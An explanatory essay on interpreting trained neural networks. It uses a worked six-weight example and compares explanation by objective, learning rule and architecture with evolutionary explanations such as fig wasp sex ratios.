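# Can a trained neural network be understood through its objective, learning rule and architecture?

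## What is known and what is not known about a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers choose the operations and their order, but not the numbers the program multiplies by. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly on examples until the outputs are good. Networks trained this way translate between languages, write software and beat the best human players at Go, but the people who build them mostly cannot explain how the networks do these things.

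Researchers disagree about what would count as an explanation of a trained network. Some want to describe the working parts, or circuits, of the finished network. Others follow Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) and want to explain the network through the short recipe that produced it: the formula that scores its outputs, the procedure that adjusts its numbers and the layout of its operations. Both sides use the same few terms, which are easiest to learn on a network small enough to work by hand.

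### A network with six weights

Suppose a bus company wants to estimate how many minutes a journey takes from its distance in kilometres and its number of stops. A simple network for this feeds the two inputs to two intermediate units, A and B, which feed one output unit. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on the total, except that A and B pass on zero if their total is negative. A unit's activation is the number it passes on. The network's architecture is the arrangement of its units and connections, together with the operations they can perform. This network has six connections, so it has six weights.

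Let the weights start as follows:

- A = 0.5 × distance + 1 × stops
- B = 1 × distance − 1 × stops
- estimate = 2 × A + 1 × B

For a journey of 4 kilometres with 2 stops, A comes to 4, B comes to 2, and the estimate is 10 minutes.

The training data are the company's records of past journeys. This journey took 14 minutes, so the 10-minute estimate was 4 minutes short. The objective function turns such errors into a score that training lowers, which is why many authors call the function the loss. A common choice is the square of the error, here (10 − 14)² = 16, averaged over many journeys.

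The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights at each step, and it is usually a form of gradient descent. Take the weight of 2 on the connection from A to the output. Raise it to 2.01, and the estimate rises to 10.04 minutes and the score drops from 16 to about 15.68. The score fell by roughly 32 times the amount by which the weight rose. Calculus gives the exact slope, 2 × (10 − 14) × 4 = −32. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its own slope:

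new weight = old weight − η × slope

The symbol η (eta) stands for the learning rate, a small number that the programmer picks. With η = 0.01, the step for this weight is

2 − 0.01 × (−32) = 2.32

If the other five weights stay the same, the estimate becomes 2.32 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 11.28 minutes, and the score falls to about 7.4. In real training, all the weights change at each step, and the next step uses different journeys. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write the rule for all the weights as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the full list of weights, t counts the steps, L is the objective function and ∇L is the gradient.

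The starting weights above are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. In practice, a random-number generator supplies them and usually shuffles the training data too. The generator starts from a number called the random seed. Training again with the same seed, code, data and hardware should give the same final weights, but changing the seed changes them.

### Four hundred billion weights

The same terms apply to large networks. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 400 billion weights. It takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Trinity Large is an "open-weight" model, meaning that its developer, Arcee AI, has put the weights online for anyone to download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has seven times as many weights, 2.8 trillion. *Moonshot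 AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported the release of its weights in July. Trinity Large is the more useful example here because its developers name the program they trained it with, so the number of weights can be compared with the length of that program.

| Term | Bus network | Trinity Large, main phase of training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | 400 billion, about 13 billion of them in use for any one token |
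| Architecture | 2 intermediate units and an output | 60 layers, most of them with 256 "experts" (blocks of weights), 4 of which act on a given token alongside one that always acts |
| Objective function | Squared error in minutes | Error in predicting the next token, plus small extra terms, one of which spreads tokens evenly over the experts |
| Learning rule | Plain gradient descent | Two refinements of gradient descent, Muon and AdamW |
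| Training data | Records of journeys | 17 trillion tokens of text and code |
| Chance elements | Starting weights, order of journeys | Starting weights, nearly all within 0.027 of zero; order of documents |

That program is a modified version of TorchTitan, which engineers at Meta wrote for training language models on many processors at once. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TorchTitan*, put the original at about 9,000 lines, 7,000 of them in the core. Arcee's modifications will have changed the count somewhat, but if it is taken as 9,000, Trinity has about 44 million weights for every line of training code. Printed fifty to a page, the lines of code would fill 180 pages and the weights would fill eight billion.

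The length of the code depends on what one counts. TorchTitan's 9,000 lines do not include PyTorch, the general library it relies on. Megatron-LM, an older program for the same job, has 269,000 lines in Liang and colleagues' comparison. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* contains the whole procedure for training a very small language model in 200 lines of ordinary Python, with no outside libraries, and he says that everything beyond this is "just efficiency". Most of the extra code in the big programs divides the work among processors and handles faults. Even at 269,000 lines, the largest of these counts, a model of Trinity's size would have about 1.5 million weights per line.

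Trinity's objective function, learning rule and architecture can be stated briefly, but the full history of how its weights came about is much longer. The code does not contain the 17 trillion tokens of training data, which are no easier to summarise than the 400 billion weights, and without them the program would not produce Trinity. The developers also made changes along the way. After initial runs showed instability in the router, which assigns tokens to experts, they changed the method for keeping the experts in balance. Late in the main run, they introduced a new way of mixing documents because they worried that long documents were spread over too many consecutive steps.

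### Everything is on view

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and score at every step of a neural network's training, and that the equations governing training are known in advance, whereas a physicist or biologist would have to infer them. The common description of neural networks as black boxes is therefore wrong about what researchers can observe. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. For some models, the public can also check the whole training process. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released enough code and instructions for others to reproduce its checkpoints (the copies of the weights saved during training) exactly.

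The bus network does not have this difficulty. Its starting weights reduce, with nothing lost, to a rule that is easy to remember: one minute per kilometre, two minutes per stop, and an extra minute for each kilometre by which the distance exceeds the number of stops. For 4 kilometres and 2 stops, the rule gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 minutes.

No one can do the same for Trinity. A complete record of how it produced a single token would list multiplications by about 13 billion weights, and someone who read it all would still not know why the token was "Paris". Lillicrap and Kording made this point about much smaller networks that classify photographs. They wrote that fewer than 100 lines of code can define such a network and that its millions of weights can be inspected, but that they could not say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. They rely on the experience of people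 who work with networks, which does not prove that a summary in words is impossible, and they allow that someone may yet find one. Seven years later, Simon and colleagues still report that the field has no unified scientific framework to explain why or how networks perform as they do.

### How-explanations and why-explanations

That last phrase combines two requests. A how-explanation gives the steps that produce a particular output. For the bus network, "four minutes for distance, four for stops, two for the excess" explains how the network reaches its estimate of 10. A why-explanation identifies what caused the system to work this way. After the training step above, the network allows 2.32 minutes per stop instead of 2 because a journey in the records took longer than the estimate, and gradient descent raised a weight in response.

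Someone can have one kind of explanation without the other. If a clerk had typed 2.32 into the program by hand, the how-explanation would be exactly the same, but the why-explanation would be entirely different. Conversely, someone who knows only that the company trained a small network on its journey records, by gradient descent on the squared error, has the outline of a why-explanation but could not say how many minutes the network allows per stop.

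Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between how-explanations and why-explanations, because someone who asks "Why did it call this cat a dog?" nearly always wants to know the steps the network took. Lillicrap and Kording also blur it when they end by advising neuroscientists to ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works, which in the terms used here means looking for why-explanations.

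### Three tests of understanding

Judging either kind of explanation requires a standard. Lillicrap and Kording regard a compact description, one short enough for a person to state, learn and use, as necessary for any meaningful understanding. They value the training recipe partly because it lets people make predictions and useful changes. Their remarks suggest three tests: whether we can describe the system briefly, predict its behavior in new cases, and change it in intended ways.

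The bus network passes all of them. We can state its rule in one sentence. From the rule, we can predict without running the program that the network will estimate seven minutes for a journey of 1 kilometre with 3 stops. If roadworks slow every stop by half a minute, we can raise the weight between "stops" and unit A from 1 to 1.25, which increases the allowance to 2.5 minutes per stop without changing the rest of the rule.

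With most things people deal with, someone can pass one test of understanding and fail another. Suppose a household's internet connection keeps failing, and one person has noticed that it drops at about eight every evening, when the neighbours start watching films. She can describe the pattern in a sentence and predict tomorrow's failure, but she can do nothing to prevent it. Her brother has found that unplugging the router for thirty seconds restores the connection, so he can change the system as he intends, but he has no idea when it will fail next. Each of them understands something about the router, and deciding which of them "really" understands it would not help them fix the connection.

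The tests need some care when applied to large networks. The full list of weights describes a network perfectly but is too long to pass the first test. Running the network on a new input gives its exact output, but that is observation. A prediction has to come from a shorter account of the network, just as the bus rule gives seven minutes without the program. Anyone with the file can overwrite a weight, but to pass the third test, the change must do what its maker wanted and leave the rest of the network's behavior unchanged.

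What someone is trying to predict also matters. The bus company might know from experience that networks of this sort, trained on a thousand journeys, are off by about two minutes on average. It could then predict the average error of a network that nobody has trained yet, but that wouldn't tell a passenger what the network will estimate for the 8.15 tomorrow.

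## The argument for explaining networks by objective, learning rule and architecture

The bus company can forecast the average error by knowing how it makes its networks, without knowing their finished weights. Lillicrap and Kording think that for large networks this is the best kind of knowledge available at present. Their argument has four steps:

1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
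2. A system that performs well in a complicated world probably has no compact description, because most of what it needs to know comes from that world.
3. The objective function, the learning rule and the architecture do have compact descriptions.
4. So people who want to understand the system should study those three components.

They hedge most of this. Compactness is necessary "at least so far", and their advice to neuroscientists holds "at least for the moment".

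### Why skill may resist a short description

Lillicrap and Kording begin with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet by their count a player who follows just three short rules, like "if your opponent has two in a row, take the third square", is unbeatable. The number of possible games of Go is greater than a 1 followed by 10⁴⁸ zeros. Even if players had only 100 sensible moves at each of 800 turns, there would be 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. If each fact about the game eliminated half of the remaining possibilities, it would take more than 5,000 facts to get down to a single game.

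A large number of possible games doesn't by itself show that good play is hard to describe. Suppose two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of two piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. With a million matches in each pile, there are far more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, but the winning strategy fits in one sentence: leave the two piles equal whenever you can.

Better evidence about Go comes from the long and mostly failed effort to distil it into instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think this effort failed because the rules of good play have a heavy tail, so someone who learns a small number of them still lacks much of the skill. They claim only that the *instantaneous* valuation of a position lacks a compact expression. Perfect play has a short description, which is to examine every possible continuation and pick the best, but no person or computer could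 carry it out.

Recognising objects is hard to compress because it relies on many facts that no one could work out from a principle. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object. Lillicrap and Kording expect short models to succeed where the world is simple, such as for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. But they report that researchers could not readily shrink classifiers for photographs below about 100,000 weights, which is still far too many to read.

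I would be a mistake to conclude from this that trained networks have no short explanation.

 

The argument shows at most that no short description could *replace* the network. An office clerk who knows that her manager always picks the cheapest supplier can explain and predict his choices without memorising the price lists. His method fits in one sentence, even though the price lists may be impossible to shorten. A network might likewise apply a fairly short method to a vast stock of facts. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a "lossy" model, one that leaves things out, might help to predict something like eye movements. They argue only that such a model couldn't do the whole task, which it doesn't need to do to serve as an explanation.

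### Writing a network by hand

Lillicrap and Kording set a test for a real description of a trained network. They imagine an "intermediate language", between the list of weights and ordinary speech, in which a programmer could write a powerful network for recognising images or playing Go without training it.

The bus network passes this test because an engineer who has only its one-sentence rule can work out six suitable weights by hand. Nobody can do this for a network that distinguishes cats from dogs.

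The test is valuable because it is hard to pass by accident. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to pointed ears can call it an "ear detector" and give a plausible account of how the network uses it. If she could write the ear detector and everything connected to it from that account, and the result recognised cats, the account would have to be mostly right and nearly complete.

However, failing the test is weak evidence of a lack of understanding. Astronomers understand a good deal about why the Sun shines, but they can't build a star. Knowing only the objective, learning rule and architecture wouldn't be enough to pass the test either, because a programmer with the training code but no photographs can't make a cat classifier.

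### From a hypothesis about brains to a view of explanation

The three components entered this debate through neuroscience. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions (another name for objective functions), that these differ between brain areas and change as an animal develops, and that the optimisation happens within an architecture already suited to the animal's problems. They give the example of a duckling, which forms a template of its parent soon after hatching and then uses it to set targets for learning other skills, such as foraging.

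These claims about what brains do could be false. For instance, brains might have no efficient way to work out which connections to change after a mistake. Marblestone and colleagues therefore argue at length that real neurons could approximate gradient descent.

Three years later, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), including Kording, made a broader proposal in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They argued that neuroscientists should try to identify the brain's objective functions, learning rules and architectures, because these would provide a compact framework for explaining why neural responses emerge. They allowed that there may be no compact model that predicts those responses. On their view, a neuroscientist might learn that a patch of cortex adjusts its connections to predict the next sound, and so learn why its cells respond to pitch, but still be unable to predict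 how a particular cell will respond to a slamming door. They compared this kind of explanation to the way natural selection explains species.

This disclaimer makes the proposal more believable but harder to test, since a failure to predict some cell's response can't count against it. The proposal still has to predict something, such as how responses would differ under a different objective. To help test it, Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers who use light to switch neurons on and off could target the signals that drive learning, and that researchers who map the brain's wiring could look for large-scale patterns instead of tracing which neuron connects to which.

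The 2016 hypotheses are also in some tension with the claim that the components are compact. If every brain area has its own objective, and these objectives change throughout childhood, the full list might be very long. Trinity Large's objective, learning rule and architecture fit in a few rows of a table, but nobody knows whether the brain's would.

### How much the genome can hold

Lillicrap and Kording are optimistic about understanding brains because animals inherit a limited amount of information. Human DNA holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, many of them redundant, and only some of its roughly 20,000 genes concern the brain. Experience has no such limit. So they hope that biologists can describe the brain's inherited anatomy and learning rules, even if nobody can describe what a brain has learned.

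Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the size of the genome with the size of the brain's wiring. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to "at least six orders of magnitude". The human genome can therefore only contain rules for making the connections. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room to list every connection, because a table of the connections among its 302 neurons would need only about 90,000 bits and its genome can hold about 200 million.

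This calculation supports less than it might seem to, because a limit of six billion bits is far from compact. At one byte per character and 3,000 characters per page, that much information would fill 250,000 pages. The useful part may be much shorter, but Lillicrap and Kording admit that no one knows how much information the non-coding DNA contributes.

The calculation also doesn't show that experience supplies the rest. Zador concludes nearly the opposite, that most animal behavior is innate. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young fostered by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador regards evolution as a second, much slower process for extracting regularities from the world, with countless lifetimes as its data. If he is right, a brain inherits a great deal of knowledge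 about the world, and Lillicrap and Kording can't simply assign principles to nature and facts to nurture.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues later tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain, and gave every unit in the large network a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so it can generate all the large network's weights. The researchers briefly trained the large network on a task, trained the small one to imitate the resulting weights, and then restarted the large network from the small one's version of them. They repeated this cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

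| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score with generated weights, before further training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to that level, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their typical sizes. On the video game BeamRider, the large network played almost as well as the trained version after its 3.3 million weights were compressed about 3,500-fold. On HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal learns to run, a network compressed 4.9-fold performed close to the final level on its first attempt. Compression also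 removed some odd strategies that ordinary training had produced, such as sliding upside down.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used a network whose units feed back into one another. On two tasks, the generated weights performed as well as directly trained weights and were far more compressible. This weakens one inference from Lillicrap and Kording's observations. If more compressible weights can produce the same skill, the difficulty of compressing an ordinary trained network doesn't show that the skill itself is complicated.

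These results don't make the networks easy to understand. The genome that reached 94% on digits consists of 1,973 numbers, and nobody can work out the shapes of the digits from them. It wouldn't pass the intermediate-language test either, because it came from training. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the starting weights but not the learning rule, so we can't tell from their results whether a brain's learning rules are short.

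### Does knowing the recipe amount to understanding the product?

People can follow a short, useful recipe without understanding how it produces the result. Brewers made beer for thousands of years from recipes short enough to memorise. They could predict roughly how a batch would turn out and make it stronger by adding more malt, but until the nineteenth century they didn't know that living yeast caused the fermentation.

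Lillicrap and Kording could answer that the brewers' recipe included a step nobody understood, whereas every line of training code is clear. Each training step is clear on its own, and anyone can check by hand how gradient descent moves a weight from 2 to 2.32. But people don't understand the combined effect of a very large number of such steps.

Proponents also defend this approach on practical grounds. Someone who knows nothing about learning can use a trained image classifier for the task it already performs, but for little else. If she knows the recipe (the objective, learning rule and architecture), she can train a new network to read X-rays. This is a good reason for engineers to value the recipe, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know why the network it already owns misread a particular X-ray.

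Ierusalem and Senin (2019) wrote *What Does It Mean to Understand?* as a direct reply to Lillicrap and Kording. They hold that understanding a network's code is different from understanding the network. In their view, if someone claims that the best model for a task has 100 layers, a person who understands neural networks should be able to answer that 101 would be better. More generally, they want a description that covers the system at every level of abstraction, leaves no unexplained jumps between levels, and still holds when new facts are discovered.

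They also dispute that compactness is what makes code understandable. They say that if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, we would still understand the code better, because a programmer can trace how a mistake in one line affects the rest, which isn't always possible with a mistake in an architecture. Lillicrap and Kording can accept this example, since programmers understand long programs in short pieces, each with a compact description. But the example does show that compactness alone doesn't explain why the code is clear.

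The demand about layers is harder to answer. Developers often do choose the number of layers by trial and error, and Arcee's engineers, who knew their own recipe completely, didn't learn that their router was unstable until they ran it. Defenders of the recipe can reasonably reply that almost no science meets this standard. Aircraft designers understand lift and still use wind tunnels. Ierusalem and Senin themselves treat their requirements as matters of degree, so failing to predict the best number of layers would show only that the understanding is incomplete. Defenders can also reply that a perfect description of the finished 100-layer network wouldn't reveal whether 101 layers would do better, either. That would take a theory connecting recipes with their results, and the recipe is at least half of what such a theory has to connect.

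### What goes missing with the data

Both 2019 papers exclude the training data from the components. Richards and colleagues treat the three components as the parts of a network that its designers specify. Lillicrap and Kording add that the data can't be communicated, because a person who heard the contents and label of every image read out would not meaningfully understand the whole. They point out that the papers introducing AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, make the same division. Each paper refers readers to the sources of its data, then gives the architecture, objective and learning rule in short equations.

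But Lillicrap and Kording also say that most of the information in a working network comes from the world. By their own account, then, the objective, learning rule and architecture leave out most of what determines the finished weights.

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) extended the argument and restored the training data to it. They claim that brains and artificial networks both work by "direct fit", adjusting huge numbers of connections to fit huge numbers of examples until they can handle new cases that fall between the old ones. On this view, a network that recognises faces need not contain a simple theory of faces. Hasson and colleagues cite both 2019 papers in support, but they state that understanding how a network works requires considering its training sample.

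In one experiment, researchers trained a network on correctly labeled images, then trained the same network again on the same images with the labels shuffled so that they no longer matched. Both times the network learned to classify nearly all of its training images, but it could classify new images only after training on the correct labels. The objective, learning rule and architecture were the same both times, so they can't explain this difference.

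In a small experiment, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a wave-shaped curve, all with inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points accurately within that range but failed outside it. They then trained the same network on an irregular curve with inputs from −15 to 15, and it predicted new points well across that wider range.

This suggests that the argument could be repaired by adding a few facts about the training data, which may explain much of a network's behaviour. "All the inputs lay between −5 and 5" describes 10,000 points and is enough to predict where the network will fail. Hasson and colleagues give a similar example with faces. A network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people recognises strangers almost perfectly, but if its developers train it only on Western faces, it will do worse on East Asian ones,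 much as people do who grew up seeing few of them. The fact that it was trained only on Western faces explains the mistakes, even though no one can summarise 200 million photographs. The impossibility of communicating all the data is therefore a weak reason for leaving data out of the explanation.

Some later work has moved in this direction. Richards and Kording co-wrote *The neuroconnectionist research programme* with Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), which named the practice of modelling brains and behavior with artificial networks "neuroconnectionism". *Beyond the reducing valve* describes such research as varying the objective function, the architecture, the learning rule and the training data.

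### Defending why-explanations

Other researchers have defended the search for why-explanations without claiming that trained networks cannot be described. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) propose training networks on tasks that people perform and checking whether the networks develop the same quirks as people. If a network trained to recognise faces shares a quirk of human face recognition, and one trained only on other objects does not, the quirk probably results from the task and needs no separate explanation.

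Cao and Yamins (2024) defend this approach on philosophical grounds in their two-part *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They hold that we understand a system when we know what its behavior depends on, including the goals that shaped the system. Their "contravariance principle" is that the harder a task is, the fewer kinds of mechanism can perform it. If a brain and a network both manage a hard task, the task's difficulty is a reason to expect them to work in similar ways internally.

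Cao and Yamins also want these models to explain how a system works. The philosophers Craver and Kaplan had earlier required the parts of an explanatory model to correspond to parts of the real mechanism. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Cao and Yamins relaxed this rule to allow for abstraction, and they offer a layered image-recognition network as a model of the primate visual pathway that satisfies the relaxed rule. They therefore don't need Lillicrap and Kording's claim that skill resists compression, since a why-explanation can be worth having even when there is a good how-explanation.

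However, the contravariance principle makes it harder to credit any one component. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. This result is consistent with Cao and Yamins's expectation that hard tasks push different systems towards similar solutions. But if several combinations of components match the brain about equally well, a neuroscientist can't use that match to determine which combination the brain uses.

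## What the theory of evolution explains, and what it leaves to history

Richards and colleagues compared explaining a brain by its objective, learning rule and architecture to explaining species by natural selection. Natural selection explains in a few sentences why species emerge. The explanation doesn't include a list of species, and biologists don't consider that a flaw. They work out the detailed family trees, called phylogenies, separately, using natural selection as a guide. If the comparison holds, researchers could use the three components to explain why networks work as they do, and fill in the details of particular networks later.

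The more natural selection explains without further detail, the more encouraging this is. Wasps are a good test case because a short formula predicts what fraction of their offspring will be male. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* describes sex allocation, the study of how parents divide their resources between sons and daughters, as among the most successful areas of evolutionary biology.

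### How many sons a wasp should have

Fig wasps breed inside figs. One or more mated females crawl into a fig and lay their eggs in its tiny flowers. Their offspring mate with one another inside the fig, and then the young females fly off to find figs of their own. The males of most species never leave. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton calculated what fraction of sons would leave a mother with the most descendants. If n mothers share a fig and lay equal numbers of eggs, the answer is

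fraction of sons = (n − 1) / (2n)

Suppose two mothers each lay 100 eggs in the same fig. A mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise, since both lead to grandchildren. If both mothers have 50 sons and 50 daughters, each mother's sons fertilise half of the 100 females, so each mother scores 100. If one mother instead has 25 sons and 75 daughters, the fig contains 75 males and 125 females. A third of the males are hers, so they fertilise about 42 females and her score rises to about 117. She does better because fewer of her sons compete with their own brothers, and they have more of her daughters to mate with.

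Once both mothers have 25 sons, each scores 150 and neither can gain by changing. With 24 or 26 sons a mother would score about 149.96, and with 50 she would score about 133. Hamilton called such a ratio "unbeatable". For any number of mothers, let one have a fraction x of sons while the others have a fraction r. Her score per egg is

(1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r]

The slope of this score at x = r is −1 + (1 − r)/r − 1/(nr). The slope is zero at the unbeatable ratio, so r = (n − 1)/(2n).

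With many mothers, the predicted fraction of sons approaches one half, because each mother's sons compete mostly with unrelated males. With one mother, it is zero, but then her daughters would have no one to mate with, so Hamilton predicted that a lone mother would have just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Male fig wasps also chew the hole through which the females escape. In one species, a single male manages this 63% of the time, and four males 89% of the time.

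The formula needs a correction for inbreeding. Female wasps develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. The table gives the corrected fractions for a species that typically has two mothers per fig. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) reports the measurements beside them, which come from many species.

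| Mothers in the fig | Hamilton's formula | Corrected for inbreeding | Measured broods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (in practice, just enough) | 0 (in practice, just enough) | 0.12 on average, across 39 species |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | On average 0.015 below each species' corrected prediction |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.29 | On average 0.043 below each species' corrected prediction |
| Many | Approaches 0.5 | Approaches 0.43 | More than half sons at unnaturally high numbers |

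The share of sons usually rises, as predicted. It fell in only two of the 33 data sets on figs with two mothers, and in one of the 25 on figs with three. The exact numbers fit less well. With three mothers, 17 of 20 species had a smaller share of sons than the corrected formula predicts. On average, the share was about a seventh below the predicted 0.29. Greeff and Kjellberg think biologists have exaggerated how closely the predictions fit.

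The figure for lone mothers is also weak support for the theory, which predicts only that they will have "just enough" sons. Researchers have tended to assume that whatever number lone mothers have is just enough. But in very large broods there is about one son for every 24 daughters, or 4% of the offspring, so the average lone mother seems to have more sons than she needs. The extra sons may benefit her if another female arrives later.

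*Sclerodermus* wasps depart further from the formula, since their broods stay overwhelmingly female even when several mothers share them. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, suggest that some mothers suppress the sons of others. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, show that cooperation between related mothers could also favour extra daughters. Either account might be right, but a theory becomes harder to refute if it gains a new assumption for each species that doesn't fit.

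Even so, Hamilton's one line of algebra explains a lot, and it works best where the sex ratio most affects a mother's reproductive success. A lone mother with 100 eggs scores 100 if half are sons, but 180 if only 10 are, provided that those 10 can fertilise all their sisters. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate the same 80% gain, and find that adjusting the ratio precisely to the number of other mothers brings a much smaller one.

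To derive the formula, Hamilton had to know, in addition to the theory of natural selection, that these wasps mate where they hatch, that the males stay there, and how many mothers share the place. If the young scattered before mating, the answer would be one half however many mothers there were. These facts about the wasps' surroundings correspond to facts about a network's training data, so the example supports Hasson and colleagues' version of the argument, which includes the data, better than it supports the original.

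### What selection leaves unexplained

The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished a trait's ultimate causes, which explain why it evolved, from its proximate causes, the bodily mechanisms that produce it. This is close to the distinction between why-explanations and how-explanations of a network.

A theory can explain why a trait evolved (its ultimate cause) without explaining how it works (its proximate cause). Females of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, have a larger share of sons when more mothers are present. In *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation*, researchers let females lay eggs in three conditions, each with a different number of mothers, then measured gene activity in the females' heads and found no differences that could account for the response. They knew why the wasps adjust their broods but still not how,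 and concluded that the mechanism must lie in the nervous system.

Researchers know more about the mechanism in fig wasps, where a mother can come close to Hamilton's ratio without responding to her rivals. Mothers lay most of their male eggs first. For example, a mother might lay 20 sons and then 160 daughters when she is alone, so that 11% of her offspring are male. If rivals leave her room for only 100 eggs, she lays the same 20 sons but only 80 daughters, and the share of males rises to 20%. Greeff and Kjellberg list seven species in which the number of sons per mother stays about the same when a second mother joins, while the number of daughters drops. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* attributes the increase in the share of males in experiments in China to this kind of interference, not to adjustment by the mothers.

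Mothers in other species do adjust the sex ratio of their offspring. Researchers have placed a mother with a second female that couldn't produce offspring because they had removed her egg-laying organ or irradiated her. In two species, the mother had more sons than she would have had alone. Researchers could not have distinguished these cases from the others by the final sex ratios alone, since both mechanisms shift the ratio in the direction Hamilton predicted.

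In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. They called by-products "spandrels", after the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on arches. Architects did not build the arches to create these spaces, although artists have decorated them. The larger share of sons in a crowded fig could be a spandrel, although selection may still have favoured the habit of laying sons first.

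Selection also doesn't determine which of several workable designs a lineage ends up with. Human and octopus eyes both form sharp images, but the nerve fibres in human eyes run in front of the light-sensitive cells, leaving a blind spot where they exit, while those in octopus eyes run behind. Both designs work well, so their usefulness can't explain the difference, which comes from how the eyes develop and what the animals' ancestors were like. *Neuroscience needs evolution* criticises neuroscientists who treat evolution as a way of finding the best solution to a given problem. Evolution modifies existing animals and has no problem set in advance, so the outcome depends on where it started.

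### How training differs from evolution

Two differences between training and evolution favour Richards and colleagues. A biologist has to work out what a trait is good for, and may get it wrong, whereas programmers write down a network's objective function. The objective also usually changes less than the conditions of natural selection do. A wasp's best number of sons depends on what the other mothers do, but the bus network's error doesn't depend on how another company's network performs.

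The learning rule is also more direct than selection. Mutations arise by chance and become more or less common depending on how many descendants their bearers have, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers can therefore trace a change in the network to the training examples that caused it, but they can rarely trace a change in a species to particular events.

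Knowing what would be best for the objective isn't enough to know what a trained network does, because gradient descent stops when the developers decide to stop it, and nothing guarantees that it has reached the best weights by then. Hamilton, by contrast, could ignore how wasps reached their sex ratio and ask only which ratio no other could beat, because he assumed that selection had had enough time and variation to find it.

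Another difficulty is that researchers don't know in advance which internal traits to count in a language model. Hamilton's trait was easy to identify, because anyone can sort wasps into males and females and count them. Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token helps researchers identify its traits about as little as knowing the goal "leave many descendants" would help someone who had never seen a wasp identify a wasp's traits.

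To explain a network, researchers can record its training, rerun it, and change one thing at a time. Biologists can neither record nor rerun most of evolution. However, a complete training history is no easier to read than the finished network, and it too needs a compact description. Pythia, a family of open language models, includes 154 checkpoints of each model, so the published history contains 154 times as many numbers as the final weights.

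### Saphra's case against just-so stories

Gould and Lewontin objected to stories that made a trait sound useful without evidence of how it arose. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, makes a similar objection to explanations of finished networks. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once believed a nesting bird was honoured to feed a cuckoo's chick. It became clear only after Darwin that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird. Saphra thinks researchers who examine only the final weights risk the same kind of mistake and should check their explanations against earlier checkpoints.

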